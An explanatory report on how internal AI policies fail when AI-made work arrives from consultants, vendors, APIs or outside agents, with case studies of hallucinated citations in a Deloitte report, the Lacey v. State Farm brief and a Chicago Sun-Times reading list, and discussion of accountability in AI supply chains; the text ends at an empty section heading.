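# Governance gaps for AI outputs that cross organizational boundaries

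## What does it mean for an AI output to cross an organizational boundary?

Organizations that use AI often have rules about which tools staff may use, what a person must check, and what must be logged. These rules bind the people and computers the organization controls, but much of the AI-made material it depends on comes from outside. Suppose a firm requires a person to review all AI-written text before publication, and it hires a consultant to write a market report. The consultant has a chatbot draft most of it, barely reads the draft, and delivers it as a finished document. Staff at the firm add the logo and publish it. Nobody at the firm used AI, so nobody there broke a rule, yet the firm has published the kind of text the rule was meant to prevent. Similar cases have happened.

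### Terms

An AI output, as used here, is anything an AI system produces that others rely on, such as a paragraph, a credit score, a hiring decision, a block of code, or an action like issuing a refund. The definitions that accompany the EU AI Act's *Article 25* are similar, giving "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" as examples of what an AI system generates. The list doesn't include actions, but it isn't exhaustive.

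The recipient is the organization that relies on an AI output made under another organization's control. A vendor is any outside organization that supplies AI systems, or work made with them, under a contract, so the consultant counts as a vendor, as does a software company. An internal AI policy is an organization's rules for how its own staff and systems use AI.

An output crosses an organizational boundary when one organization controls how it is produced and another relies on it. The boundary depends on who can give orders to whom. An employee who pastes a contract into a personal chatbot account at home is still inside the boundary because the employer can forbid this and discipline the employee, though the rule may be hard to enforce. A consultant at the next desk is outside it unless her contract puts her under the firm's rules.

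The EU AI Act places duties mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for something other than private purposes. The maker of the chatbot is a provider and the consultant is a deployer. On a plain reading, the firm that receives the report is neither, because it never used an AI system.

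### Four routes in

An AI output can cross an organizational boundary as a finished deliverable, such as a consultant's report, a design, a translation or some code. The recipient acquires it through ordinary procurement without receiving the AI system, and the file doesn't have to show how the vendor made it.

When a purchased product has AI inside, the recipient operates the system or at least logs in to it. Examples include recruitment software that ranks applicants and accounting software that flags odd expense claims. The AI may be the reason for the purchase, or it may arrive in a routine update two years later, when nobody is reviewing the contract.

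A company can also send requests from its own software to a model that another organization hosts. It does this through an API (application programming interface), the agreed format in which programs exchange requests and replies. The address that receives the requests is called an API endpoint. The model is usually a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and which developers can build into many products. For example, a bank might build its customer chatbot on an AI company's large language model. The bank writes the instructions and decides what happens to each answer, but it does not control the model.

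AI outputs can also cross organizational boundaries through agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction. A supplier's agent might log in to a retailer's ordering portal, compare stock levels, and place or cancel orders. The output is the changed order book, so there may be no document for anyone at the retailer to read. Agents are less common than chatbots, but the gap is likely to shrink. In the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), 15% of respondents said their organization used agents, and another 53% said it was planning or considering them. Those figures cover organizations' own agents, but an agent that works on a customer's or supplier's systems is an outside agent there.

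The routes can combine: if the consultant's chatbot is one company's product that calls a second company's model, the report has crossed two boundaries before it reaches the firm.

### What an internal policy takes for granted

A firm's internal AI policy might have five rules. Staff may use only approved tools. A person must review AI output before anyone acts on it or publishes it. Staff must log their requests to the AI and its responses. They must disclose AI use to clients and readers, and report incidents to a named officer. These rules are sensible inside the firm, and each depends on a fact that usually holds there.

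An organization can disclose only the AI use it knows about. A list of approved tools assumes that someone at the organization can inspect and test a tool before approving it. Human review assumes the power to change or stop the output, because finding a mistake does no good if the reviewer can neither correct nor withhold it. Logging assumes that the organization holds the records, including the output's provenance (how, by whom and with what tools it was made). Incident reporting assumes that the organization is responsible for the failure, so that a report to its own officer reaches someone with both the duty and the authority to act.

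The pairing is slightly oversimplified because review and logging also require knowledge, but it lets us check each assumption against each route.

| What the policy assumes | Finished deliverable | Product with AI inside | API call to an outside model | Another organization's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The organization knows that AI produced the output | Only if the vendor tells it | Often in part; updates can add AI | Yes, its own software makes the call | Not always; the agent may use an ordinary account |
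| It can inspect and test the AI | It can check the work, not the tool | It can test behavior, rarely the model inside | It can test replies, not training data or design | It can watch actions, not instructions or model |
| It can change or stop the output | Yes, until it uses or publishes the work | It can switch off the feature if the vendor allows | It can stop calling; the vendor controls the model | It can cut off access, but some actions are hard to undo |
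| It holds the records | No, prompts and drafts stay with the vendor | Only those the vendor makes available | Yes for requests and replies, no for the vendor's side | Only for actions on its own systems |
| It is the one who answers | To its readers, yes | In part, along with the vendor | To its own customers, mostly | Unsettled between the two organizations |

The recipient has more power over a finished deliverable, such as the consultant's report, than over anything else in the table, since it can rewrite every sentence or throw the report away. But it has no reason to do so, because its review rule covers AI text and nobody has told it that the report is AI text. Reviewing everything that comes in, whoever or whatever wrote it, would catch many errors and is probably the easiest fix for short documents. But a firm hires a consultant partly so that it doesn't have to redo the work. Even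 checking every claim in the report wouldn't show whether the consultant had pasted the firm's confidential sales figures into a public chatbot, which is the kind of thing the approved-tools rule is meant to prevent.

API calls seem relatively safe because the recipient's own programmers wrote the code, know that a model is answering, and can save every request and reply. The recipient can stop calling the model at any time, but it cannot keep the version that passed its tests if the vendor updates or retires it. The approval then stays on the list even though the tested version is no longer available.

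When an AI agent acts across an organizational boundary, the records needed to explain its action may be split between the organizations. The retailer's log may show that a supplier's account canceled an order at 3:12 a.m., but it will not show what instructions the agent had, what it read before it acted, or whether any person approved the cancellation. Those facts, if anyone kept them, are in the supplier's files. Each organization may have logged everything its own policy requires, but neither can explain the event alone.

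### How far do policies reach suppliers in practice?

Few surveys ask directly whether an organization's AI rules cover its suppliers' AI. Most ask related questions, and the best measured of these is whether organizations know if their suppliers use AI, though the data come mainly from lawyers. *The great AI disconnect* (Warren, 2026) reports that 68% of corporate legal professionals did not know whether their outside law firms used AI. The underlying Thomson Reuters Institute survey had 1,514 respondents in 27 countries in October and November 2025, but they included law firms, tax firms and government offices, so the 68% comes from a much smaller group. The Association of Corporate Counsel (2025), which represents in-house lawyers, surveyed 657 in-house professionals in 30 countries and found that 59% did not know whether their law firms were using generative AI on their matters.

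Neither sample is random. The institute drew its sample from Thomson Reuters' own lists and kept only people familiar with AI, which should, if anything, make them more likely to have asked whether their firms use it. The association ran its survey with Everlaw, which sells litigation software. Still, two surveys with different samples both found that most clients didn't know whether their firms used AI. Some of those law firms may not use it at all. Asking doesn't always help, either, as a corporate tax director in Britain told the institute that firms reply, "Yes, no, well sometimes... we don't know."

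Visibility is little better for purchased products. Ncontracts, which sells vendor-management software to financial institutions and so benefits from alarm about this problem, reported in 2026 that 72% of institutions were only partially aware of which of their vendors use AI. None felt extremely confident about managing the risk. According to MBA NewsLink's *Ncontracts*, a trade-press item on the survey, 173 financial services professionals responded between November 2025 and January 2026. "Partially aware" could mean anything from having a nearly complete list to having a vague suspicion. But banks and similar firms have run formal vendor checks for years, so they are probably ahead of most other buyers.

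There is less evidence on whether recipients write their AI rules into the terms they set for suppliers. ACC Docket's *The Transparency Gap* reports that 80% of respondents to the 657-person survey neither require nor encourage their law firms to use generative AI. The Thomson Reuters Institute found that fewer than 20% of corporate clients mandate AI use through guidelines or requests for proposals. Both figures concern whether clients push their firms toward AI, so they don't quite measure missing control. A client that forbids AI or insists on disclosure could be among the 80%. The figures do show that most clients have left the matter to the law firm. About two-fifths of law and tax firms told the institute that different clients had given them opposite instructions.

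The most direct number comes from *Enterprise AI Due Diligence*, an online summary of a September 2025 survey by Ethisphere and two partners. It reports that 15% of 136 organizations put AI clauses in their codes of conduct for vendors, and that 14% had audited at least half of their vendors. The sample is small and the summary is written for companies that sell to large buyers, so the 15% is a rough indication at best. It fits the advice in *Managing AI Risk* (2026), a memo to company boards from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. The memo observes that many organizations have vetted AI vendors under their traditional vendor-risk policies, and argues that AI tools need checks and contracts of their own.

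A much larger dataset covers only what companies publish about themselves. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, reviews the public disclosures of 2,972 companies. Some 40% reported oversight of AI by the board or a committee, but only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. So most large companies do not publicly claim to have the second of the five rules above, even for themselves. Only one in five had policies on sharing data with outside AI vendors, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report*. Companies may have rules they don't publish, so these shares are probably too low. But a data-sharing policy governs what leaves the company, so even a strict one can have no bearing on the AI outputs that come back.

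*Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports on hour-long structured interviews with 15 people in Ireland and the UK, whose companies ranged from a few dozen employees to more than 100,000. Ten of the 15 raised a concern the researchers label "blind faith in third-party compliance". Participants felt that even a site visit would not let them trust a supplier's governance. One participant's company had to choose outside firms to look after its data. It could test its own security but had to trust the data centers' security, so the participant concluded that the company could not assure its own clients that its AI systems were secure. Four participants worried that data vendors might fake the consent of the people whose data they sold.

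The interviewees also disagreed about the last assumption in the table, who is responsible. Some were certain that the AI provider was responsible, no matter who had built the parts. Others thought that responsibility had become less clear because development was spread over many firms. People in non-technical jobs tended to hold outside providers or the compliance department responsible. The interviews can't show how common these views are, because the sample was only fifteen people from the researchers' own professional networks, but they show that experienced staff at companies with working AI governance can hold opposite views on who is responsible.

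Research on the wider field is consistent with this, but little of it covers AI outputs that cross organizational boundaries. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published up to August 2025, in which researchers questioned or observed people who build AI in companies. It reports progress within companies, including formal policies, mandatory checklists, oversight boards and, in some leading firms, AI criteria in procurement. Between companies, however, responsibility is spread over many parties, each with little access to the others' data and knowledge. The developers of a general-purpose model may never see how real users behave in the products that other firms build on it, and those firms may know little about the model's design choices. A service provider may be unable to audit its system for bias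 without sensitive data that a separate organization holds. The review uses the term "accountability horizon", from a 2023 paper by Cobbe and co-authors, for the point in a supply chain beyond which an organization cannot see who contributes what.

They add that supply chains received "relatively limited attention" in the studies they read. Most of those studies dealt with older predictive systems, which one company more often built by itself. They also point out that researchers have studied engineers, responsible AI specialists and designers more than legal and procurement staff, who are most likely to write an internal AI rule into a supplier's contract.

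## What has gone wrong when AI-made work came from outside?

Few studies follow an AI output from one organization to another, so most of the detailed evidence comes from failures that became public. Three from 2025 can be reconstructed from letters between a consultant and a government client, sworn statements from lawyers at two firms, and a newspaper owner's public explanations. In each case an AI system made up (or "hallucinated") books, articles or court decisions, and the recipient passed them on as real.

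### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth A$439,000, or about US$290,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*.

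The employment department controlled AI use by its consultant, Deloitte, more tightly than most recipients do. In a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance later released, Deloitte said its team had proposed using generative AI and had set out the tools, risks and safeguards. After an internal assessment, the employment department agreed to one use: ChatGPT-based tools, running under the department's own license and on its own cloud account, would help analyze the system's code.

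The errors came from a much more routine task. Just before delivery, the Deloitte team used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI platform, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Staff gave the AI the full source list, the draft citations and a style guide, but some of the citations it returned were wrong. Deloitte's letter didn't make clear whether the team had used the department's ChatGPT or another copy. Either way, the department had agreed to the use of AI for code analysis, and nobody had asked it about using AI for footnotes.

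Deloitte trained the whole team to check AI outputs against source materials, and staff reviewed the outputs, but they corrected some errors and missed others. Its report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote and an article by Carolyn Adams that doesn't appear to exist. It also contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025).

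The department could see every footnote in the report, but Deloitte had the prompts and drafts. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, identified the errors. The department learned of them from a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review* on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report, and asked Deloitte for an answer by the end of the day.

Deloitte and its client then disagreed about what the firm had disclosed. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations of the errors' "nature and cause". Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, disputed this in a letter of 8 September, which her department released under freedom of information law. She wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologized at once but had described the errors as poorly transcribed citations and had never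 blamed AI. She added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. That policy was the department's main protection against AI use it hadn't approved, and the department had no way to see whether Deloitte's staff were following it.

Rishniw asked for the final installment back, A$97,587.11, roughly a fifth of the price, and Deloitte agreed to repay it. Deloitte stood by its findings and sent a corrected report, which the department put online on 3 October. Tadros and Karp counted more than a dozen deleted references and footnotes. The new version disclosed the AI use that the department had approved, but Deloitte's list of changes did not mention any disclosure of the AI use that had caused the errors. On its web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the department described the update as a small number of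 corrections to references and footnotes. The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026. The letters it released contain no new rule for consultants.

### Lacey v. State Farm

Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, jointly represented Jacquelyn Lacey in her suit against the insurer State Farm in a federal court in California. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, as special master to handle a dispute over which documents State Farm could keep confidential. A court filing, C.D. Cal. (2025), contains his order on what followed and the lawyers' sworn accounts.

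K&L Gates enforced a strict AI rule with software that blocked its lawyers from each generative AI tool until they had completed training on it. Neither of its lawyers working on the brief had access. As far as anyone knows, the block worked, but the false citations came by email from outside the firm.

Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for a trial and had little time. On 9 April 2025 he sent K&L Gates an outline of the arguments. He had prepared it with help from Google's Gemini and two legal research tools, CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool, but he didn't say so. Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, wrote the brief from the outline. He checked the cases he had found himself but not those in the outline, because he had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. Ryan Keech, the K&L Gates partner, assumed that Ellis George would check the citations when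 it finalized the brief, while Copeland assumed that the people drafting it had already done so. According to the lawyers, Ellis George filed the brief on 14 April. The citations had crossed between the firms twice, first in the outline and then in the finished draft.

K&L Gates could see every citation and look it up in a legal database, but it could not see where the citations had come from. Wilner found the brief persuasive enough that he wanted to read the cases, and he discovered that one quotation wasn't in the decision cited for it and that another decision didn't seem to exist. He emailed the lawyers, and about two hours later they filed a version without those two items. Vahedy's covering email called the errors inadvertent. About half a dozen AI errors remained. Wilner learned of the AI use only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath. By his count, about nine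 of the 27 legal citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited authorities didn't exist.

Wilner struck the briefs and denied Lacey's motion for documents, though he acknowledged that she was not at fault. He ordered the two firms, but not Lacey, to pay $31,100, most of which covered his own fees. K&L Gates argued that it deserved no sanction because it had strict policies, had used no AI and had no reason to doubt a trusted partner. Wilner called its lawyers' conduct "deeply troubling" and held the firms jointly liable. The order changed no rule at either firm or at the court. Wilner relied on deterrence, reasoning that lawyers will avoid the shortcut if they might lose a motion over fake law.

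### The Chicago Sun-Times reading list

On Sunday, 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* came with a 64-page summer guide called "Heat Index". Ten of the 15 books on its reading list didn't exist. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had asked ChatGPT for recommendations, and he told Beres and Warzel (2025) that he hadn't checked the results. *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, their article, also reports a quotation from a Cornell food anthropologist who doesn't seem to exist.

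Buscaglia's work crossed two organizational boundaries before it reached the paper's readers. He sold it to King Features, a Hearst company that supplies newspapers with comics and columns, which then sold the guide to the *Sun-Times*, *The Philadelphia Inquirer* and possibly others. King Features had what it called a strict policy against creating material with AI, and it said Buscaglia hadn't disclosed his use, according to Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*. Buscaglia said King Features had seemingly accepted his first draft without substantive changes.

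The two newspapers had different rules. Using AI to produce content violated company policy at the *Inquirer*, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025). Chicago Public Media, which owns the *Sun-Times*, had only circulated a first draft of an AI policy to its staff. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* points out that a staff policy would not have covered the guide anyway, because a third party produced it. Both papers listed the same invented books, so the *Inquirer*'s firm internal policy made no difference. This comparison covers only two newspapers, but it is the closest to a controlled one that these cases offer.

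Both papers had the complete text before printing and put their logos on the cover. The *Sun-Times* newsroom never saw the section because the circulation department had bought it to save money. Victor Lim, a vice president at Chicago Public Media, told 404 Media that nobody at his organization had reviewed it (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). Staff had wrongly assumed that a newspaper publisher would edit its own inserts.

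Readers found the mistake. A book blogger posted the list on Instagram on Monday evening, and a follower's post about it spread the next morning. The *Sun-Times* published a holding statement at 9:19 a.m. on Tuesday. Melissa Bell, chief executive of the paper's owner, at first thought the photograph of the list was an AI-generated joke. The paper did not charge subscribers for the section and removed it from the electronic edition, according to *That AI-generated list of fake books was published by a Hearst subsidiary* (Kennedy, 2025). King Features dropped Buscaglia. Most of the other damage was to the paper's reputation and is hard to value in money.

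Unlike the other two recipients, the *Sun-Times* announced a new rule. Licensed material must now clearly identify its source and not look like the newsroom's own work, and a new standards team must review it with editors. The *Inquirer* said only that it was looking at ways to vet supplements better.

### Later cases, including two from 2026

In November 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described similar errors in another Deloitte report, written for a Canadian provincial government that was short of nurses and doctors. The report cited several fake studies and attached real researchers' names to them.

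In June 2026 an investigation found that a 2025 paper on the benefits of AI by KPMG, another of the large accounting and consulting firms, was full of AI hallucinations, according to *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI* (Moon, 2026). KPMG published the paper for general readers rather than delivering it to a client. Unlike a client, a company that copied the paper's claims into a board presentation would have had no contract and no final installment to demand back. It would also have had no reason to suspect AI, beyond a general wariness of consultants' papers.

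The second 2026 case may involve deceit. In August, Robles (2026) reported in *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* that a US appeals board found a contractor may have used AI to falsify financial documents in a payment dispute. A legal expert told Robles that the federal government is "fully unprepared" for how bad AI-driven procurement fraud will get. Because the board's finding was tentative, the case is weaker evidence than the court filing in Lacey, but it shows a limit of disclosure rules. Copeland admitted his AI use once Wilner asked the lawyers directly, and Buscaglia admitted his to reporters, so a routine question beforehand might well have been enough to reveal it. A contractor who forges records will answer that question falsely, and the recipient then won't know that AI produced the documents or have a trustworthy record of how they were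 made.

### Were these just failures to check a supplier's work?

A skeptic could say that AI has little to do with these failures, because organizations have always bought shoddy work without checking it, and ordinary quality control would have caught these errors.

This view has a lot of merit. In the three 2025 cases, the recipients had the full text and, at some stage, the power to correct it. Wilner needed only a database search to discover that a case was missing, and a book blogger could tell that the titles were wrong. Bell took much the same view in her apology, which Belshaw quotes in part in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*. She wrote that "AI didn't submit the stories, or send them out to partners" and that people did. The new *Sun-Times* rule doesn't mention AI and would have made as much sense in 1995.

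The Deloitte case fits this reading less well, because Deloitte did check and still missed errors. Reading a document for sense doesn't catch invented references, which look like real ones and often support a true statement. Lacey's lawyers pointed out that the law in their brief was largely correct, and Wilner accepted that the hallucinations "weren't too far off the mark" on substance, but he thought this was a weak excuse. Someone has to look up every reference, and people tend to skip this tedious work when they trust whoever sent the document.

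That trust used to be a sensible shortcut. A careful lawyer who gives a page number has usually opened the book, so a colleague can check something else. Vahedy took this shortcut when he verified his own cases but not Copeland's, and the *Sun-Times* took it when it relied on King Features. But a chatbot supplies page numbers without anyone having opened the book, and a recipient who doesn't know that AI was involved will still assume that someone has.

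Not knowing about the AI also made the repairs worse. When Wilner flagged two citations, Keech was confident that the problem went little further and thought formatting and submission difficulties had probably caused it. Had he known that some citations came from an AI tool, he would have had good reason to suspect all of them. He eventually checked every one. In Australia, Deloitte's staff first told the department that the errors were limited to citations and references. But Deloitte also had to correct the summary of a court case, which it had put through the same AI tools.

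I think the skeptic is mostly right about prevention, since checking each reference would have stopped all three failures before publication or filing. But undisclosed AI use better explains why competent people didn't think such a check was necessary, and why K&L Gates and Ellis George removed two bad citations and left the rest.

### What the known cases leave out

These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because they include only the failures somebody noticed. Invented references are unusually easy to expose, since anyone can check whether a cited book exists. Analysis that is shallow, or wrong in a way only a specialist would see, is much less likely to make the news, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

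In all three 2025 cases an outsider found the error. Such cases make recipients look worse at spotting AI mistakes than they are, because when a recipient catches an invented source in time, it sends the work back and no journalist hears about it. Governments and courts are probably overrepresented too, since the public can obtain their letters and filings, while a company that receives a bad report can settle the matter privately.

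Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many outside deliverables contain AI output. Nobody knows this, partly because many clients don't know whether their suppliers use AI. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI errors embarrassed governments, enough to show that the problem isn't confined to one country or one consultant. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, has warned that invented citations are increasing, according to *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026). That may well be true, but GPTZero has a commercial interest in the claim, and reported cases would rise even at a constant error rate as more people use AI and look for its mistakes.

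### The three 2025 cases compared

The last row refers to the five assumptions behind internal AI policies: knowledge, inspection, control, records and responsibility.

| | Deloitte report | Lacey brief | *Sun-Times* guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Employment department | K&L Gates | *Chicago Sun-Times* |
| Recipient's AI rule | Approved AI for code analysis only | Blocked AI tools until lawyers had trained on them | Draft staff policy |
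| Where the output crossed | Consultant to client, in the final report | Ellis George to K&L Gates in an outline, then back in a draft | Freelancer to King Features, then to the newspaper |
| What the recipient could see | The footnotes, not the prompts or the late AI use | The citations, not their origin | The full text, which nobody reviewed |
| Who found the error | An academic; a journalist told the department | The special master | A book blogger |
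| What it cost | A$97,587.11 repaid by Deloitte; at least two corrected versions | $31,100 from the two firms; the client lost her motion | Section withdrawn, subscribers not charged, public apology |
| What changed | Report now discloses the approved AI use; no new rule in the released letters | No rule; the sanctions were meant to deter | Licensed content must show its source and pass editors' review |
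| Which assumptions failed | Knowledge, inspection and records for the late AI use; responsibility split, with a dispute over who had reported what | Knowledge, inspection and records; K&L Gates shared liability for another firm's AI use | Knowledge, inspection and records; the paper took the blame for a supplier's work |

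## Why can nobody be accountable even when every supplier passes its own checks?

In the three 2025 cases, somebody skipped a check that would have caught the error, so it is fairly easy to say who should have done what. Other failures have no obvious culprit. An output that passes through several organizations' systems can be wrong or unfair even when each organization carries out every check expected of it.

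Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, treat accountability as an arrangement in which someone has to explain their conduct to a body, such as a regulator, that can question the explanation and impose consequences. This arrangement only works if somebody can explain what happened.

### From many hands to many companies

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. An article from NEBHE, a New England higher-education body, credits the political scientist Dennis Thompson with naming this "the problem of many hands". In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, where groups write software that often includes components written by other groups. She listed three more barriers to accountability: people accept bugs as a fact of life, they blame the computer, and software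 companies claim ownership of their products while refusing liability for them. Software licenses at the time typically disclaimed responsibility for any harm, even harm from a defect. Nissenbaum called the result a "vacuum" of accountability.

The buyer at least had the disk, and the program on it stayed the same. Cobbe and colleagues argue that online services have changed the problem, because a developer now builds a product by connecting services that other companies run on their own computers and continue to control. Even a home thermostat may depend on data from a national weather service, which collects readings from other people's thermometers.

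No manager has authority over twenty separate companies the way a bank's managers have authority over its employees. If twenty employees build a faulty credit model, the managers can order all of them to hand over their notes, and a court can hold the bank liable without deciding which of them made the mistake.

The supply chain may also differ from one output to the next. Cobbe and colleagues describe a video system that, when it detects a face, sends a request to a separate recognition service, which may then trigger an alert in a third system, depending on who the person is. A list of suppliers that was complete in January may therefore not match the chain behind an output in June. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists gaps between the organizations in a supply chain among the conditions that make accountability for AI unachievable.

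### Control, knowledge and legal duty

An organization can often see only a step or two along its supply chain, a limit called the accountability horizon. Cobbe and colleagues point out that this limit applies in both directions. An employer may not know which data trained the model that ranks its applicants, and the model's developer may not know that anyone is using it to rank applicants.

To judge how dangerous a system is, an assessor needs to know how the developer built and tested it and what people are using it for. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both, or controls enough of both, to assess the risk reliably.

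The law can put the main duty on the organization with the least control. EU data protection law, for example, places most of the responsibility on the controller, which decides how and why to process personal data, and less on the processor, which follows the controller's instructions. On the usual reading, the customer of an AI service is the controller and the provider is the processor. But the customer may be a small business with no AI staff. It can't see inside the model, and it usually has to accept a standard contract that lets the provider change or withdraw the service at will. The EU's highest court has held that the facts outweigh the labels in a contract, so a provider can turn out to be a controller after all, but this helps the customer only if somebody sues or persuades a regulator to investigate.

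*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a user may not know about a risk that someone else in the chain created. A supplier may keep what it knows to itself, probably for commercial confidentiality. It may not realize that it has created the risk. Or the risk may come from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and appear only once someone uses them together. Disclosure rules would help with secrecy, and better testing would reveal some of the risks that suppliers miss. Neither does much about interactions, because a supplier that has only one of the parts can't test the combination.

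Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, published a review of the Cobbe paper that goes further than the paper does, concluding that it may be impossible to identify which company, or which combination of companies, caused a given output. That is probably right for some chains, but the Cobbe paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often this happens. In principle, an investigator can run the chain again with one part changed and see whether the output changes. Usually they can't because an old version no longer exists or its owner won't allow the test. These obstacles are serious but removable.

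### What engineers see as their job

Besides being unable to see or control the rest of the chain, people may not think it is their responsibility. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI, from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. Most agreed that AI could do harm, but they tended to think that someone earlier or later in the chain should prevent it.

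One researcher had developed a general method for improving model accuracy. Another interviewee compared his work to making pipe-making equipment. He didn't know how he could stop the harm if a customer used the pipe for gun barrels, "because I didn't make the gun". An engineer in the middle of the chain had assembled a translation demo from other people's components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, and he expected whoever used the demo next to know about bias. "I believe that the final responsibility lies at the client's side," he said.

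The technical lead of a company that built virtual-reality software for defense clients was relieved that program managers stood between him and the people using it. A user-experience researcher knew all his current clients and was confident that none of them did harmful things, but he thought he would lose track of them once the product had about 10,000.

Widder and Nafus heard this as sincere rather than as buck-passing. Software engineering teaches people to divide a system into modules so that nobody has to understand all of it. That is a sensible way to write code, but it also gives everyone a reason to treat harm as somebody else's specialty. The interviewees were not indifferent to harm. One company canceled a contract after news coverage of what its customer was doing with the software, and one team kept putting off a job that involved tracking garment workers until the client went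 away.

The interviews predate ChatGPT, and the sample is small and almost entirely male, so they can't show how common these attitudes are now. But the developer of a general-purpose model is even further from most final uses than these engineers were.

### A map of the supply chain

A list of who supplies whom would make it easier to decide who should answer for what. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest attempt at one. It began with 36 major developers of AI models, such as OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral AI. For each developer, a program searched Google for news of partnerships, deals and investments, month by month from November 2022, and collected the pages it found. A language model read each page twice and recorded who was involved in each relationship the page described, what kind of relationship it was, and which way the goods or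 money went. The result covers more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organizations, or 4,520 after the researchers dropped those that rarely appeared.

Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-connected organizations. Among the 3,677 companies with established ties to other companies, the top 10% account for about 80% of the relationships. The map includes 1,204 companies in AI models, but relationships there are as concentrated as if about 28 companies shared them equally. For the 740 companies in chips and computing, the equivalent number is about 18.

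Cen and colleagues report that concentration is rising, and both the share held by the top 10% and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, support this. But the number of equally connected companies that would match the data has also risen, which by itself suggests less concentration. Many small companies have probably joined while the largest have grown even faster, so the trend is less clear than the current level of concentration.

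Concentration has mixed effects on accountability. If thousands of products depend on a few models, a fault in one model can spread to every product that uses it. Concentration also means a regulator could reach much of the industry through a handful of companies, though those companies have the money to influence the rules.

The map shows how quickly a chain gets complicated. According to one entry, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, used OpenAI's models through a license from Microsoft. According to another, IBM rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one. An IBM client might then get one answer from an IBM model and the next from an OpenAI model.

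The map has large gaps, though, for a recipient trying to trace an output. Public documents leave out private deals, and the searches were in English. About 80% of the relationships appear in only one document in a given month. The researchers checked 50 entries by hand and found 45 entirely correct and one partly wrong. They couldn't check the other four because the sources were unavailable. This suggests that most entries are accurate, but the check can't reveal missing ones. Coverage is best for the large model developers and weaker for the ordinary businesses that rely on their outputs. A recipient also can't tell from a press release about a partnership which version of a model produced a particular answer.

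### Four systems in a hospital

Even a perfect map of a recipient's suppliers is not always enough to make someone accountable. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from four vendors, where each system has passed its own assessment.

Before surgery, System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications. During the operation, System B advises on the anesthetic dose and is more cautious when A has rated the patient high-risk. After surgery, System C monitors vital signs on the ward and warns staff when a patient is getting worse. It also uses A's rating, setting a more sensitive alarm for high-risk patients and a less sensitive one for low-risk patients so that nurses don't face constant false alarms. System D helps allocate beds and plan discharges, partly using C's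 estimates.

The vendor of System A then releases a routine update that recalibrates the model on a larger and more recent group of patients, making its scores more accurate for elderly people. But B and C were designed around the old scores, so C may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

Better information could make C worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital treats a predicted risk of 10% or more as high. The old version of A gave a typical 82-year-old a score of 12%, which was too high, so these patients got the sensitive alarm. The new version gives them the correct score of 8%, so they get the less sensitive one. C's vendor had tested that setting on patients the old version scored as low-risk, few of whom were over 80. If older patients show smaller changes in heart rate or temperature before they deteriorate, C will now warn the nurses later than it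 used to.

Each party can defend what it did. A's vendor announced its update in a plan beforehand and has test results showing that it improved the product. C's vendor changed nothing. The hospital has no test for the four systems as a group and may see only a few more late alarms in a busy month, though it seems the natural party to blame because it connected them. The law might not prompt such a test either. Schnurr thinks the update would probably not count as a "substantial modification", the kind of change that triggers new duties under the EU AI Act, if regulators judged it on its own.

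Schnurr made up this hospital to illustrate a legal problem, so it isn't evidence of how often such cases happen. But the mechanism is familiar in machine learning, where a model that worked well on one kind of input often does worse when the input changes. CERRE's corporate members, which include Apple and Microsoft, supported the series and commented on it.

### A hiring pipeline

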